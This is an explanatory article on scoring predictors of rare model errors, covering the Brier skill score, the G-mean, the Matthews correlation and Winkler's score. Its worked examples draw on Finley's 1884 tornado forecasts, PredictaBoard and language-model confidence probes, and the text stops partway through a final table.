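# The Brier skill score and the G-mean for judging predictors of rare model errors

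## Predicting when a model is wrong: the task and the measures

An error predictor is a classifier that estimates whether each output of another model is wrong. The outputs may be translations, solutions to maths problems or code. Such predictors are hard to evaluate because mistakes are often rare. If a model gets one in twenty answers wrong, a predictor that never reports an error is right 95% of the time, even though it detects no errors.

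The Brier skill score and the G-mean both give no credit to a predictor like that. The Brier skill score comes from weather forecasting and applies to predictors that output probabilities. The G-mean applies to predictors that output a yes or a no, and machine-learning researchers use it mainly on data where one class is much larger than the other.

### What error predictors are for

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for error predictors, lists three options for an operator who knows that a model will probably get an input wrong: reject the input, redirect it to a more reliable system, or have a human supervise it.

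Rejection, in which a classifier abstains when it is likely to be wrong, is the oldest of these. The 2021 survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* dates the field to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970.

Rerouting matters more now that operators can choose between cheap and expensive language models. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers fitted to a language model's internal activations, to estimate before the model produced any output whether it would solve a problem. A router used these estimates to choose a model from a pool for each problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

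Where human experts are scarce, a natural use for an error predictor is to choose which outputs they review. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had three language models translate 15,493 passages of Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. Few people can check the resulting 46,479 translations. The best way of ranking them by risk was a quality score from a panel of three stronger models, which saw the Pali and the translation but no human version. Reviewing the riskiest 10% caught 81.6% of the major errors in a calibration sample of 3,000. This probably overstates how well the method works, because the sample deliberately included many risky translations and the same three models also decided which translations had major errors, this time with access to a human translation. The score was still the best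 of the signals tested against 500 translations that Metzger labelled personally.

Errors tend to be rare in these settings because people mostly deploy models that usually work. Metzger estimates that 12.2% of the translations contain some error and only 2.9% contain a major one, so errors are rarer still under a stricter definition. One of the models that Lugoloobi and colleagues probed failed to solve 8% of its maths problems, but a small coding model in the same study failed to solve 86% of its programming problems, even with five attempts at each.

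Error predictors also differ in what information they use. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the word assessor only for a predictor that estimates the probability that a model will succeed on an input without using the model's answer. They distinguish assessors from verifiers, which examine the answer. The probes for maths problems are assessors, and the panel that scored Pali translations is a verifier. The same measures apply to both. An assessor estimates the probability of success, so its probability of an error is one minus that estimate.

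### Probabilities and labels

Some error predictors output a probability, while others output only a label. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026), a language model estimates its chance of answering a maths problem correctly in one attempt, as a whole number from 0 to 100, and is told not to start solving the problem. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a reviewing model accepts or rejects each answer, and the model that wrote the answers can revise the rejected ones.

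To turn probabilities into labels, the predictor flags every answer whose probability of being wrong exceeds a threshold. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, treats estimating a probability, such as the chance of rain tomorrow, as a statistical problem separate from deciding how to act on it, such as whether to take an umbrella. Scikit-learn's classifiers use a default threshold of 0.5, which the documentation describes as a poor choice for most uses. A doctor looking for tumours may want to flag a patient at a much lower probability, because a missed cancer does far more harm than another test.

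Converting a probability into a label is irreversible. At a cut-off of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same label.

Probabilities, unlike labels, can also be poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match observed frequencies. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports an experiment in which models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python coding tasks before attempting it. Every model tested predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Overconfident estimates can still produce correct labels, because if the tasks a model fails get its lowest estimates, a suitable cut-off will separate failures from successes perfectly.

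### Measures for labels

Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. An error predictor flags 80 of the answers, and 30 of the flagged ones are wrong. Four counts describe everything that happened, and together they make up the confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 50 |
| Correct answers | 50 false positives (FP) | 900 true negatives (TN) | 950 |
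| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

"Positive" here means "wrong", since the predictor is meant to detect errors. Meteorologists use the same table with plainer names. *Forecast verification*, a guide to methods for checking forecasts, calls the four cells hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives.

The usual measures for labels are all short formulas in these counts. *N* is the total number of answers.

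| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (π) | (TP + FN) / N | 0.05 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | 0.93 |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.60 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.947 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.375 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.46 |
| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.547 |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.774 |
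| G-mean | √(sensitivity × specificity) | 0.75 |

The base rate is the share of answers that are wrong. It depends on the model and the questions, not on the error predictor. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the predictor flags, here 30 of 50. Specificity is the share of correct answers that it does not flag, here 900 of 950.

Sensitivity and specificity mean little separately, because a predictor can raise its sensitivity by flagging more answers. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, models that reviewed their own answers detected errors at the highest rate of any arrangement tested, but they also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct, a specificity of 0.65. Self-review did not significantly improve accuracy, while review by a model from a different family did, even though it found fewer errors. The false rejections did little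 harm only because the answering model rarely changed its answer in response. It did so after 3 of 18 false rejections, and all 3 answers became wrong.

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are real errors, here 30 of 80, and it matters to whoever has to read the flagged answers. It can be low even when sensitivity is fairly high. One risk score that Metzger tried combined how unusual the Pali passage was with how much the translation differed from those of the other models. Reviewing the riskiest 20% of translations by that score would catch an estimated 60.6% of major errors, close to the sensitivity in the example above. Precision would be only 8.9%, compared with 37.5% in the example, so a reviewer would read about eleven translations for each major error found.

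F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, an average that lies closer to the smaller of the two. Its value depends on which class counts as positive. If correct answers were the positives in the example, the same flags would give an F1 of 0.96 instead of 0.46. For this reason, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, recommend stating the positive class with every F1 value.

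Youden's J, balanced accuracy and the G-mean all combine sensitivity with specificity. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it carries the same information as J on a different scale. The G-mean is the square root of sensitivity times specificity, so it is low whenever either rate is very low.

Now compare the predictor in the example with one that flags nothing. It is right about all 950 correct answers and wrong about all 50 errors, so its accuracy is 0.95. That beats the 0.93 of the predictor that found 30 errors. The reason is visible if one writes accuracy as a weighted average:

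$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi) \times \text{specificity}$$

With a base rate of 0.05, specificity has nineteen times the weight of sensitivity in accuracy. A predictor that flags nothing has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its accuracy is 0.95 but its G-mean is √(0 × 1) = 0. Flagging everything also gives a G-mean of 0, because specificity is then 0. The documentation of imblearn's *geometric_mean_score*, a standard software version of the measure, notes that the G-mean is traditionally zero whenever a classifier recognises no examples of at least one class.

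Baygin and colleagues constructed a more extreme example, with 100 positives among 10,000 cases. A rule that always answered "negative" had an accuracy of 0.990, and a screening model that caught 80 of the 100 positives had an accuracy of 0.949. People have drawn the wrong conclusion from such accuracies, most famously about Finley's tornado warnings of 1884.

Openlayer's *Geometric mean*, the documentation of a commercial tool for testing models, uses "geometric mean" for a different measure, the square root of precision times recall. In the example, that measure is 0.47, while the G-mean defined above is 0.75.

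### Measures for probabilities

None of the formulas so far can score a probability without a threshold. The Brier score (BS) can. It is the mean squared difference between each forecast and what happened:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that answer $i$ is wrong, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is correct. A lower score is better. A forecast of 0.7 contributes a squared error of 0.09 if the answer is wrong and 0.49 if it is correct. Forecasting successes instead of errors gives the same score, because replacing $p_i$ with $1 - p_i$ and $y_i$ with $1 - y_i$ leaves the squared difference unchanged.

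The Brier score has the same weakness as accuracy. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the model errs 5% of the time, and so assigns a 0.05 probability of error to each of the 1,000 answers. Each of the 50 wrong answers contributes 0.95² = 0.9025, and each of the 950 correct ones contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, for an average of 0.0475. That looks excellent on a scale where 0 is perfect and a forecast of 0.5 for everything scores 0.25, but the forecaster cannot distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. *Forecast verification* warns that the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without real skill.

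Skill, in the meteorological sense, is accuracy relative to a reference forecast: the simple forecast that a predictor must beat to be worth having. Weather forecasters often use climatology, the long-run frequency of the event. The equivalent for an error predictor is the base rate, given to every case, and its Brier score is always π(1 − π), which is the 0.0475 just computed. The Brier skill score (BSS) measures the improvement on the reference:

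$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\text{BS}_{\text{reference}}}$$

The Brier skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as good as the reference, and negative for a worse one, with no lower limit. It is also called the scaled Brier score or D². The scikit-learn function *d2_brier_score* computes it, using the class proportions in the scored data as the reference.

Computing a BSS requires probabilities, which the confusion matrix above does not contain. Suppose that the predictor gives one probability of error to all 80 flagged answers and a lower one to the other 920. A calibrated predictor would give 0.375 to the 80, since 30 of them are wrong, and about 0.022 to the 920, since 20 of them are wrong. An overconfident predictor might give the same two groups 0.90 and 0.02. The table compares both predictors with the reference forecast and shows the G-mean at two thresholds.

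| Forecast | Probability for the 80 | Probability for the 920 | BS | BSS | G-mean, threshold 0.5 | G-mean, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibrated | 0.375 | 0.022 | 0.0383 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Overconfident | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.0604 | −0.27 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At a threshold of 0.2, the calibrated and overconfident predictors flag the same 80 answers, so they have the same G-mean. Their skill scores differ greatly because the overconfident predictor gives a 90% chance of error to 50 correct answers, and squaring the differences makes such large errors count heavily. Using the base rate for every answer would be better than using its probabilities. At the default threshold of 0.5, the calibrated predictor flags nothing and its G-mean drops from 0.75 to 0, although its probabilities are unchanged. The BSS is computed directly from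 the probabilities, but the G-mean depends on the threshold used to turn them into labels, so a reported G-mean is hard to interpret without its threshold.

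## Finley's tornado warnings of 1884

In March 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began forecasting tornadoes twice a day for 18 districts of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. He classified conditions in each district as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. In July he published the results for March, April and May. The high percentages of correct forecasts started a dispute that produced several measures still in use under other names.

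Murphy (1996) pools the three months into one table in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the dispute. The positive class here is a tornado, not a model's error.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6%. Later writers, including Stephenson (2000) in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, often present this figure as Finley's own claim. According to Murphy, Finley's paper gave only percentages by district and month, with no pooled table and no comment on the results. Accuracy calculated from the counts ranged from 94.3% in March to 98.6% for the eight-hour forecasts in May.

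Tornadoes may have occurred in some of the 72 cases counted as false alarms. Finley counted a tornado forecast as correct only if a funnel cloud's path lay clearly inside the district during the forecast period, and he warned that the 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the territory. He forecast about twice as many tornadoes as observers reported, and Stephenson thinks the sparse network explains most of this excess.

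### Gilbert's reply and the accuracy paradox

The best-known reply came two months later from G. K. Gilbert of the US Geological Survey. In *Finley's Tornado Predictions*, Gilbert objected that Finley had treated forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult, although tornadoes were very rare. Someone who forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions, without studying the weather, would have been right 2,752 times, an accuracy of 98.2%.

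A letter to *Science* signed "G." had already made the same point in August, saying that "an ignoramus in tornado studies" could reach 95% accuracy. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, quote the letter and note that the problem was only recently named the accuracy paradox.

Finley and the "never" forecaster disagree only on the 100 occasions when Finley forecast a tornado. Finley was right on 28 of them and the "never" forecaster on the other 72, so "never" has 44 more correct forecasts. A set of positive predictions beats "never" on accuracy only if more than half of them are right, which means a precision above 0.5. Finley's precision of 0.28 was about 15 times what random warnings would have achieved at a base rate of 1.8%, but it was still too low to beat "never" on accuracy.

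Accuracy can even rise when a forecaster discards information. Stephenson considers what would have happened if Finley had tossed a coin after each tornado forecast and kept the forecast only on heads. About 14 hits and 37 false alarms would remain, and accuracy would rise to 97.4%.

Gilbert also proposed something better. The first attempt was the number of hits divided by all occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed, 28/123 = 0.228. Gilbert considered this unfair, because it tends to be higher for common events than for rare ones, and so asked how many hits would have come by luck. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of 2,803 occasions, so 100 forecasts placed at random would have produced about 1.8 hits. Subtracting these from the top and bottom of the fraction gives

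$$\frac{28 - 1.8}{123 - 1.8} = 0.216$$

Gilbert used the word "skill" for the surplus over chance. Meteorologists later generalised the idea into a formula that works with many measures of accuracy *A*. Sun, Bobra and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Solar Flares Using CNN and LSTM on Two Solar Cycles*, give it in this form:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{A_{\text{forecast}} - A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{reference}}}$$

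If *A* is the Brier score, a perfect forecast scores 0, so this is the Brier skill score. If *A* is plain accuracy and the reference forecast is always "no tornado", Finley's skill is −44/51, or about −0.86.

In 1889 the meteorologist H. H. Clayton criticised Gilbert for basing his reference on the frequency of the event in the same period that the forecasts covered. A forecaster could not have known that frequency in advance, so Clayton preferred the historical one. Murphy agrees that a reference taken from the sample understates skill, since it gives the forecaster no credit for recognising that a season is unusual. A BSS also understates skill in this way when its reference is the base rate of the scored data, as it is for the BSS values calculated below.

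### Peirce's measure

The philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce took a different approach in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, which appeared in *Science* in November 1884. Suppose that an infallible forecaster made a share *i* of the forecasts, and that someone ignorant of the future made the rest, forecasting a tornado at random with some probability *g*. When a tornado does occur, the infallible forecaster always predicts it and the guesser predicts it with probability *g*. When none occurs, only the guesser ever raises an alarm. Therefore

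$$\text{sensitivity} = i + (1-i)g, \qquad 1 - \text{specificity} = (1-i)g$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *g* and leaves *i* = sensitivity + specificity − 1. For Finley, *i* is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. His forecasts were as good as a mixture in which 52% came from an infallible forecaster and the rest from someone who forecast a tornado at random about one time in eighteen.

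This is Youden's J, named after Youden for his 1950 paper on medical tests. Meteorologists also reinvented it, and one of their names for it, the True Skill Score, has spread to other fields. Sun and colleagues, for example, use it to choose which version of a solar flare model to keep.

Finley's G-mean is √(0.549 × 0.974) = 0.73. The table compares Finley's forecasts with the coin-toss version and with "never".

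| Measure | Finley | About half the warnings dropped at random | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.982 |
| Sensitivity | 0.549 | 0.275 | 0 |
| Specificity | 0.974 | 0.987 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.28 | 0.27 | undefined |
| F1 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Youden's J | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| G-mean | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0 |

Accuracy ranks the three in the opposite order to F1, J, balanced accuracy and the G-mean.

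### The warnings as probabilities

Finley gave no probabilities, so a Brier skill score requires some assumption about what the warnings meant. The crudest is that "tornado" means a probability of 1 and "no tornado" a probability of 0. Each wrong forecast then contributes a squared error of 1 and each right one contributes 0, so the Brier score is the share of forecasts that were wrong, 95/2,803 = 0.0339. The base rate is 0.0182, and giving it to every case scores 0.0182 × 0.9818 = 0.0179. The BSS is therefore

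$$1 - \frac{0.0339}{0.0179} = -0.90$$

If Finley's warnings are treated as certain forecasts, his Brier skill score is far worse than that of someone who announced a 1.8% chance of a tornado every time. Judged by his G-mean of 0.73, he seems a useful forecaster. The two measures disagree because the warnings separate tornado cases from others quite well but are much too confident as probabilities. Of the 100 tornadoes he forecast, 72 did not occur.

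When every forecast is 0 or 1, the Brier score equals one minus accuracy, so it is subject to the same accuracy paradox. The coin-toss version has a BSS of −0.48, while "never", read as a probability of 0, scores higher at −0.02. A BSS calculated from 0-or-1 labels therefore has the same fault that Gilbert found in Finley's percentages.

It is also unfair to Finley, who wrote only that conditions were favourable. The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen suggested a better way to read such forecasts in 1893, which was to tabulate the weather that followed each kind. A tornado occurred after 28 of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, a frequency of 0.28, and after 23 of the 2,703 others, a frequency of 0.0085. These frequencies can replace the 1s and 0s:

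| Forecast | Probability after a warning | Probability otherwise | BS | BSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings as certainties | 1 | 0 | 0.0339 | −0.90 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0.0182 | −0.02 |
| Base rate | 0.0182 | 0.0182 | 0.0179 | 0 |
| Observed frequencies | 0.28 | 0.0085 | 0.0153 | +0.14 |

The BSS rises from −0.90 to +0.14, although Finley's warnings are the same. Any threshold between 0.0085 and 0.28 recovers the original 100 warnings from the new probabilities, so the G-mean is still 0.73.

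The skill score is still only +0.14, even though the forecasts caught more than half of the tornadoes, because most of the remaining error comes from the tornadoes that Finley missed. The squared errors add up to 50.1 for the base-rate forecast and 43.0 for the observed frequencies. The 23 missed tornadoes account for 22.6 of the 43.0, because each came after a forecast of less than 1%.

### The best Brier skill score for a label

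No other pair of probabilities would have given Finley's warnings a higher BSS on these data. The maximum is the square of the Matthews correlation, a standard measure for yes/no labels:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient for Finley's warnings is 0.377, and its square is 0.142. It is the ordinary correlation between two variables that take only the values 0 and 1, here the warning and the tornado. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) notes that the coefficient, named after a 1975 paper by Matthews, is identical to one that Yule introduced in 1912.

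The proof takes three steps. Let *w* be the share of cases with a warning, *q*₁ the frequency of tornadoes after a warning, and *q*₀ the frequency otherwise.

First, a label divides the cases into two groups, and a forecaster who knows only the label must give every case in a group the same probability. The average of a group's outcomes is the number with the smallest mean squared difference from them, so the best probabilities are *q*₁ and *q*₀.

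Second, the total variance of the outcomes, π(1 − π), is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between the group averages. The within-group part is the Brier score of the best probabilities, and the between-group part is *w*(1 − *w*)(*q*₁ − *q*₀)². Since π(1 − π) is also the Brier score of the reference forecast,

$$\text{BSS}_{\text{best}} = \frac{w(1-w)(q_1-q_0)^2}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

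Third, the covariance between the warning and the outcome is *w*(1 − *w*)(*q*₁ − *q*₀). Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations, √(*w*(1 − *w*)) and √(π(1 − π)), gives the correlation. Squaring the correlation gives the same fraction as above, so BSS<sub>best</sub> = MCC².

The MCC is undefined for "never", because its formula divides by the number of warnings, which is zero. The best BSS is 0, since a forecaster who treats all cases alike cannot improve on the base rate.

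The number 0.142 was in print 65 years before Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle calculated it early in 1885 as a measure of Finley's success, multiplying Peirce's 0.523 by *q*₁ − *q*₀, which is 0.271. Murphy shows that this product equals the squared correlation. In *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, Beh places such work 15 to 20 years before the main contributions of Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who are usually credited with starting the statistics of association.

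Forecasts with many different probabilities obey a similar rule. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out that the BSS is the same quantity as R², the share of variance explained, in its sums-of-squares form. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that such an R² can never exceed the squared correlation between prediction and outcome. The size of the gap follows from a decomposition of the Brier score by Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*. With *F* for the forecast, *Y* for the outcome, ρ for their correlation, σ for standard deviations and μ for means, it can take the form

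$$\text{BSS} = \rho^2 - \left(\frac{\sigma_F}{\sigma_Y} - \rho\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\mu_F - \mu_Y}{\sigma_Y}\right)^2$$

For Finley's warnings, treated as forecasts of 0 or 1, the Brier skill score is 0.142 − 1.022 − 0.017 = −0.90. The last term is the penalty for forecasting more tornadoes than occurred, and it is tiny. Nearly all of the loss comes from the middle term. Forecasts that have a correlation of 0.38 with the outcome should have 0.38 times its standard deviation, but Finley's have 1.39 times.

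The squared correlation is an upper limit on the BSS for these data, because it uses frequencies known only after the forecasts were made. Finley's monthly counts allow a fairer test. In March and April together, tornadoes followed 25% of warnings and 0.6% of other forecasts. Using these as the probabilities for May gives a BSS of 0.13, compared with 0.15 using May's own frequencies. The loss is small partly by luck, because the share of warnings that came true varied widely: 14% in March, 44% in April, and in May 80% for the eight-hour forecasts and 14% for the sixteen-hour ones.

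The gap can be much larger. *Cell-Type-Specific Expression Is Hard to Predict from Bulk* (2026), a study of gene activity, reports predictions with a median squared correlation of 0.232 and a median R² of −0.012. A correction fitted on one set of tissue donors and tested on others raised the median R² from 0.006 to 0.139.

### Misses and false alarms

Ebert and Milne criticize Doolittle's product. They argue that a forecaster's job is to match forecasts to the weather, so a measure of skill should show how much of what happened the forecaster predicted, as Peirce's does. Doolittle's second factor measures how often the forecasts came true, which Ebert and Milne consider backwards. They make the same objection to F1 because it includes precision.

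They also want a measure for rare disasters to treat a miss as worse than a false alarm. In their example, two forecasters each have 5 hits and 500 correct negatives. The first has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and the second has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. The first scores higher on Peirce's measure (0.82 against 0.50) and on the G-mean (0.91 against 0.71). The squared Matthews correlation is 0.41 for both, because swapping the numbers of misses and false alarms doesn't change it.

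This is a good argument for judging a tornado forecaster by J or the G-mean, but precision still matters. Someone who hears a warning wants to know how likely a tornado now is. That probability, 28%, depends on the base rate as well as on sensitivity and specificity. J also doesn't weigh the two kinds of error by the harm they do. In Finley's data, one miss lowers J by 1/51 and one false alarm lowers it by 1/2,752, so a miss counts 54 times as much, only because cases without a tornado were that much more common. Peirce dealt with costs separately in the same paper, with a formula for the average profit per forecast.

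## PredictaBoard: forecasting which questions a language model will fail

Pacchiardi and colleagues built PredictaBoard to test assessors, which estimate, before a language model answers a question, how likely it is to answer correctly. These estimates are already probabilities, unlike Finley's warnings, which had to be converted into probabilities before their Brier score was very informative.

The benchmark contains the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and engineering. The researchers converted each question into numbers in four ways, ranging from counts of short word sequences to embeddings from an OpenAI model. They trained three classifiers on each version: two forms of logistic regression, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The 41 models, four versions of the text and three classifiers make 492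 pairs of a model and an assessor.

PredictaBoard trains the assessors on one part of MMLU-Pro and tests them on another. In a harder test, the assessors predict results on BIG-Bench Hard, a different collection of 5,761 questions, without further training. BIG-Bench Hard results are available for only 38 of the models, with none for the three versions of GPT-4o.

PredictaBoard's main measure combines accuracy with predictability, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable and would rank first on predictability alone. The measure is the largest share of questions that an operator can let the model answer, using the assessor's estimates to choose them, while keeping its error rate on those questions below a limit such as 10%.

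The benchmark evaluates the assessors on their own with the Brier score, a variant called Winkler's score, and AUROC. AUROC is the probability that an assessor gives a higher risk of error to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen correct one. It depends only on the order of the estimates, and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

### Comparing models of different accuracy

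Pacchiardi and colleagues call the raw Brier score "inconvenient" for comparisons across language models, because its scale depends on how often each model is right. The reason becomes clear from the score of an assessor that gives every question the same probability of error, *c*. Its squared error is (1 − *c*)² on the share π of questions that the model gets wrong, and *c*² on the rest:

$$\text{BS}(c) = \pi(1-c)^2 + (1-\pi)c^2 = \pi(1-\pi) + (c-\pi)^2$$

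The last term disappears when *c* equals π, so the best constant forecast is the base rate, which scores π(1 − π). That score is 0.25 for a model that fails half the time, 0.09 for one that fails 10% of the time and 0.0099 for one that fails 1% of the time. A Brier score of 0.10 therefore shows considerable skill for the first model, but for the other two it is worse than always forecasting the base rate.

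The paper opens with an illustration in which system A answers 66% of questions correctly and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132. System B answers only 50% correctly, but its assessor scores 0.029. The skill scores are

$$\text{BSS}_A = 1 - \frac{0.132}{0.34 \times 0.66} = 0.41, \qquad \text{BSS}_B = 1 - \frac{0.029}{0.50 \times 0.50} = 0.88$$

B's assessor has 88% less squared error than always predicting the base rate, and A's has 41% less. An operator who can reject risky questions might well prefer model B, even though it is less accurate than model A.

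Raw Brier scores would have put these two assessors in the same order, but they can mislead when the question sets being compared differ in difficulty. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a linear probe to estimate whether the language model Qwen3-14B was about to give a correct answer. The probe had a Brier score of 0.081 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and a slightly better 0.076 on SimpleQA-Verified, a much harder set. Qwen answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 7% of the others. The BSS, calculated from the study's figures, is 0.59 on TriviaQA and −0.25 on SimpleQA-Verified, where the probe did worse than a constant forecast of the base rate.

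### Reliability and resolution

A low skill score can mean that an assessor fails to distinguish risky questions from safe ones, or that it distinguishes them well but assigns the wrong probabilities. Murphy's 1973 decomposition of the Brier score measures these two faults separately.

Put all questions with the same forecast into one group. Group *k* contains a share *w*ₖ of the questions, its forecast is *f*ₖ, and the model's error rate in it is *o*ₖ. Within a group the forecast is constant, so the formula above gives its mean squared error as *o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ) + (*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)². As with Finley's two groups, the total variance π(1 − π) is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them. Combining these two facts gives

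$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (f_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (o_k - \pi)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Despite its name, reliability is a penalty for poor calibration, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when the groups' error rates differ more. Uncertainty is the Brier score of the reference forecast, and therefore

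$$\text{BSS} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Suppose that a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and an assessor uses only three probabilities:

| Forecast risk of error | Questions | Errors | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| 80% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The base rate is 0.2, so uncertainty is 0.16. Reliability is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0² + 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.0105. Resolution is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.018. The BSS is (0.018 − 0.0105)/0.16, or about 0.05.

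If the assessor had forecast the observed rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, reliability would be 0 and the BSS would be 0.11. If it had instead forecast 95% for the riskiest group, reliability would be 0.022, which is more than the resolution, so the BSS would be −0.02. The order of the questions is the same in all three cases, so AUROC is always 0.71. The same 400 questions exceed a threshold of 0.2 each time, so the G-mean at that threshold is always 0.69.

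An assessor that outputs only yes or no sorts the questions into two groups. Resolution divided by uncertainty then equals the squared Matthews correlation, which was also the upper limit on the Brier skill score for Finley's warnings.

Most assessors have the opposite problem. They output so many different probabilities that nearly every question would form its own group. Each group's error rate would then be 0 or 1, and resolution would equal uncertainty even for a useless assessor. Researchers therefore pool similar forecasts into bins, which makes the decomposition approximate. Xi and colleagues found that with ten bins, the three parts reproduced their probe's Brier scores to within 0.001.

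Their results for Qwen3-14B show where the probe's skill came from and how it was lost. The last column is calculated from the others:

| Question set | Share correct | BS | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | BSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.59 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.196 | 0.51 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.177 | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.246 | 0.28 |
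| SimpleQA-Verified | 0.066 | 0.076 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 | −0.25 |

The probe was trained only on TriviaQA, but its calibration carried over almost perfectly to EntityQuestions. On SimpleQA-Verified, both parts of the score were poor. Perfect recalibration would raise the BSS only to 0.004/0.061, about 0.07, because the probe could hardly distinguish the few questions Qwen would get right from the rest.

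### Winkler's score

PredictaBoard does not report the BSS. To compare assessors across language models it uses a score that Robert Winkler proposed in 1994. Like the BSS, it is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for the base rate. The two scores start from the same quantity, the improvement on the base rate for each question:

$$\alpha_i = (\pi - y_i)^2 - (p_i - y_i)^2$$

They differ in what they divide it by. The paper's formula uses probabilities of success, but in terms of errors the two scores are

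$$\text{BSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i}{\pi(1-\pi)}, \qquad \text{Winkler} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i}{\beta_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \begin{cases}(1-\pi)^2 & \text{if } p_i > \pi \\ \pi^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The divisor β is the largest possible improvement over the base rate π for a forecast on the same side of it as the assessor's. When the assessor forecasts a higher risk than π, the largest improvement is (1 − π)², from a forecast of 1 followed by an error. When it forecasts a lower risk, the largest improvement is π², from a forecast of 0 followed by a correct answer.

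This changes the weights a great deal when errors are rare. With a base rate of 5%, Winkler's score gives forecasts below the base rate 19 times the weight they have in the BSS, and forecasts above it one nineteenth. An assessor that knows the true risk *q* of a question has an expected improvement of (*q* − π)² on that question. If the risk is 50%, this contributes 0.22 in Winkler's score and 4.3 in the BSS, before averaging over questions. If the risk is 1%, it contributes 0.64 in Winkler's score and 0.03 in the BSS. Winkler's score therefore gives more credit for recognising a question with a 1% risk than for recognising one with a 50% risk. That seems poorly suited to finding rare errors, though it may suit an operator who wants to know which questions need no checking.

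The scores can even differ in sign. For the three-group example, where the base rate is 20%, they are:

| Forecasts for the three groups | BS | BSS | Winkler's score |
|---|---|---|---|
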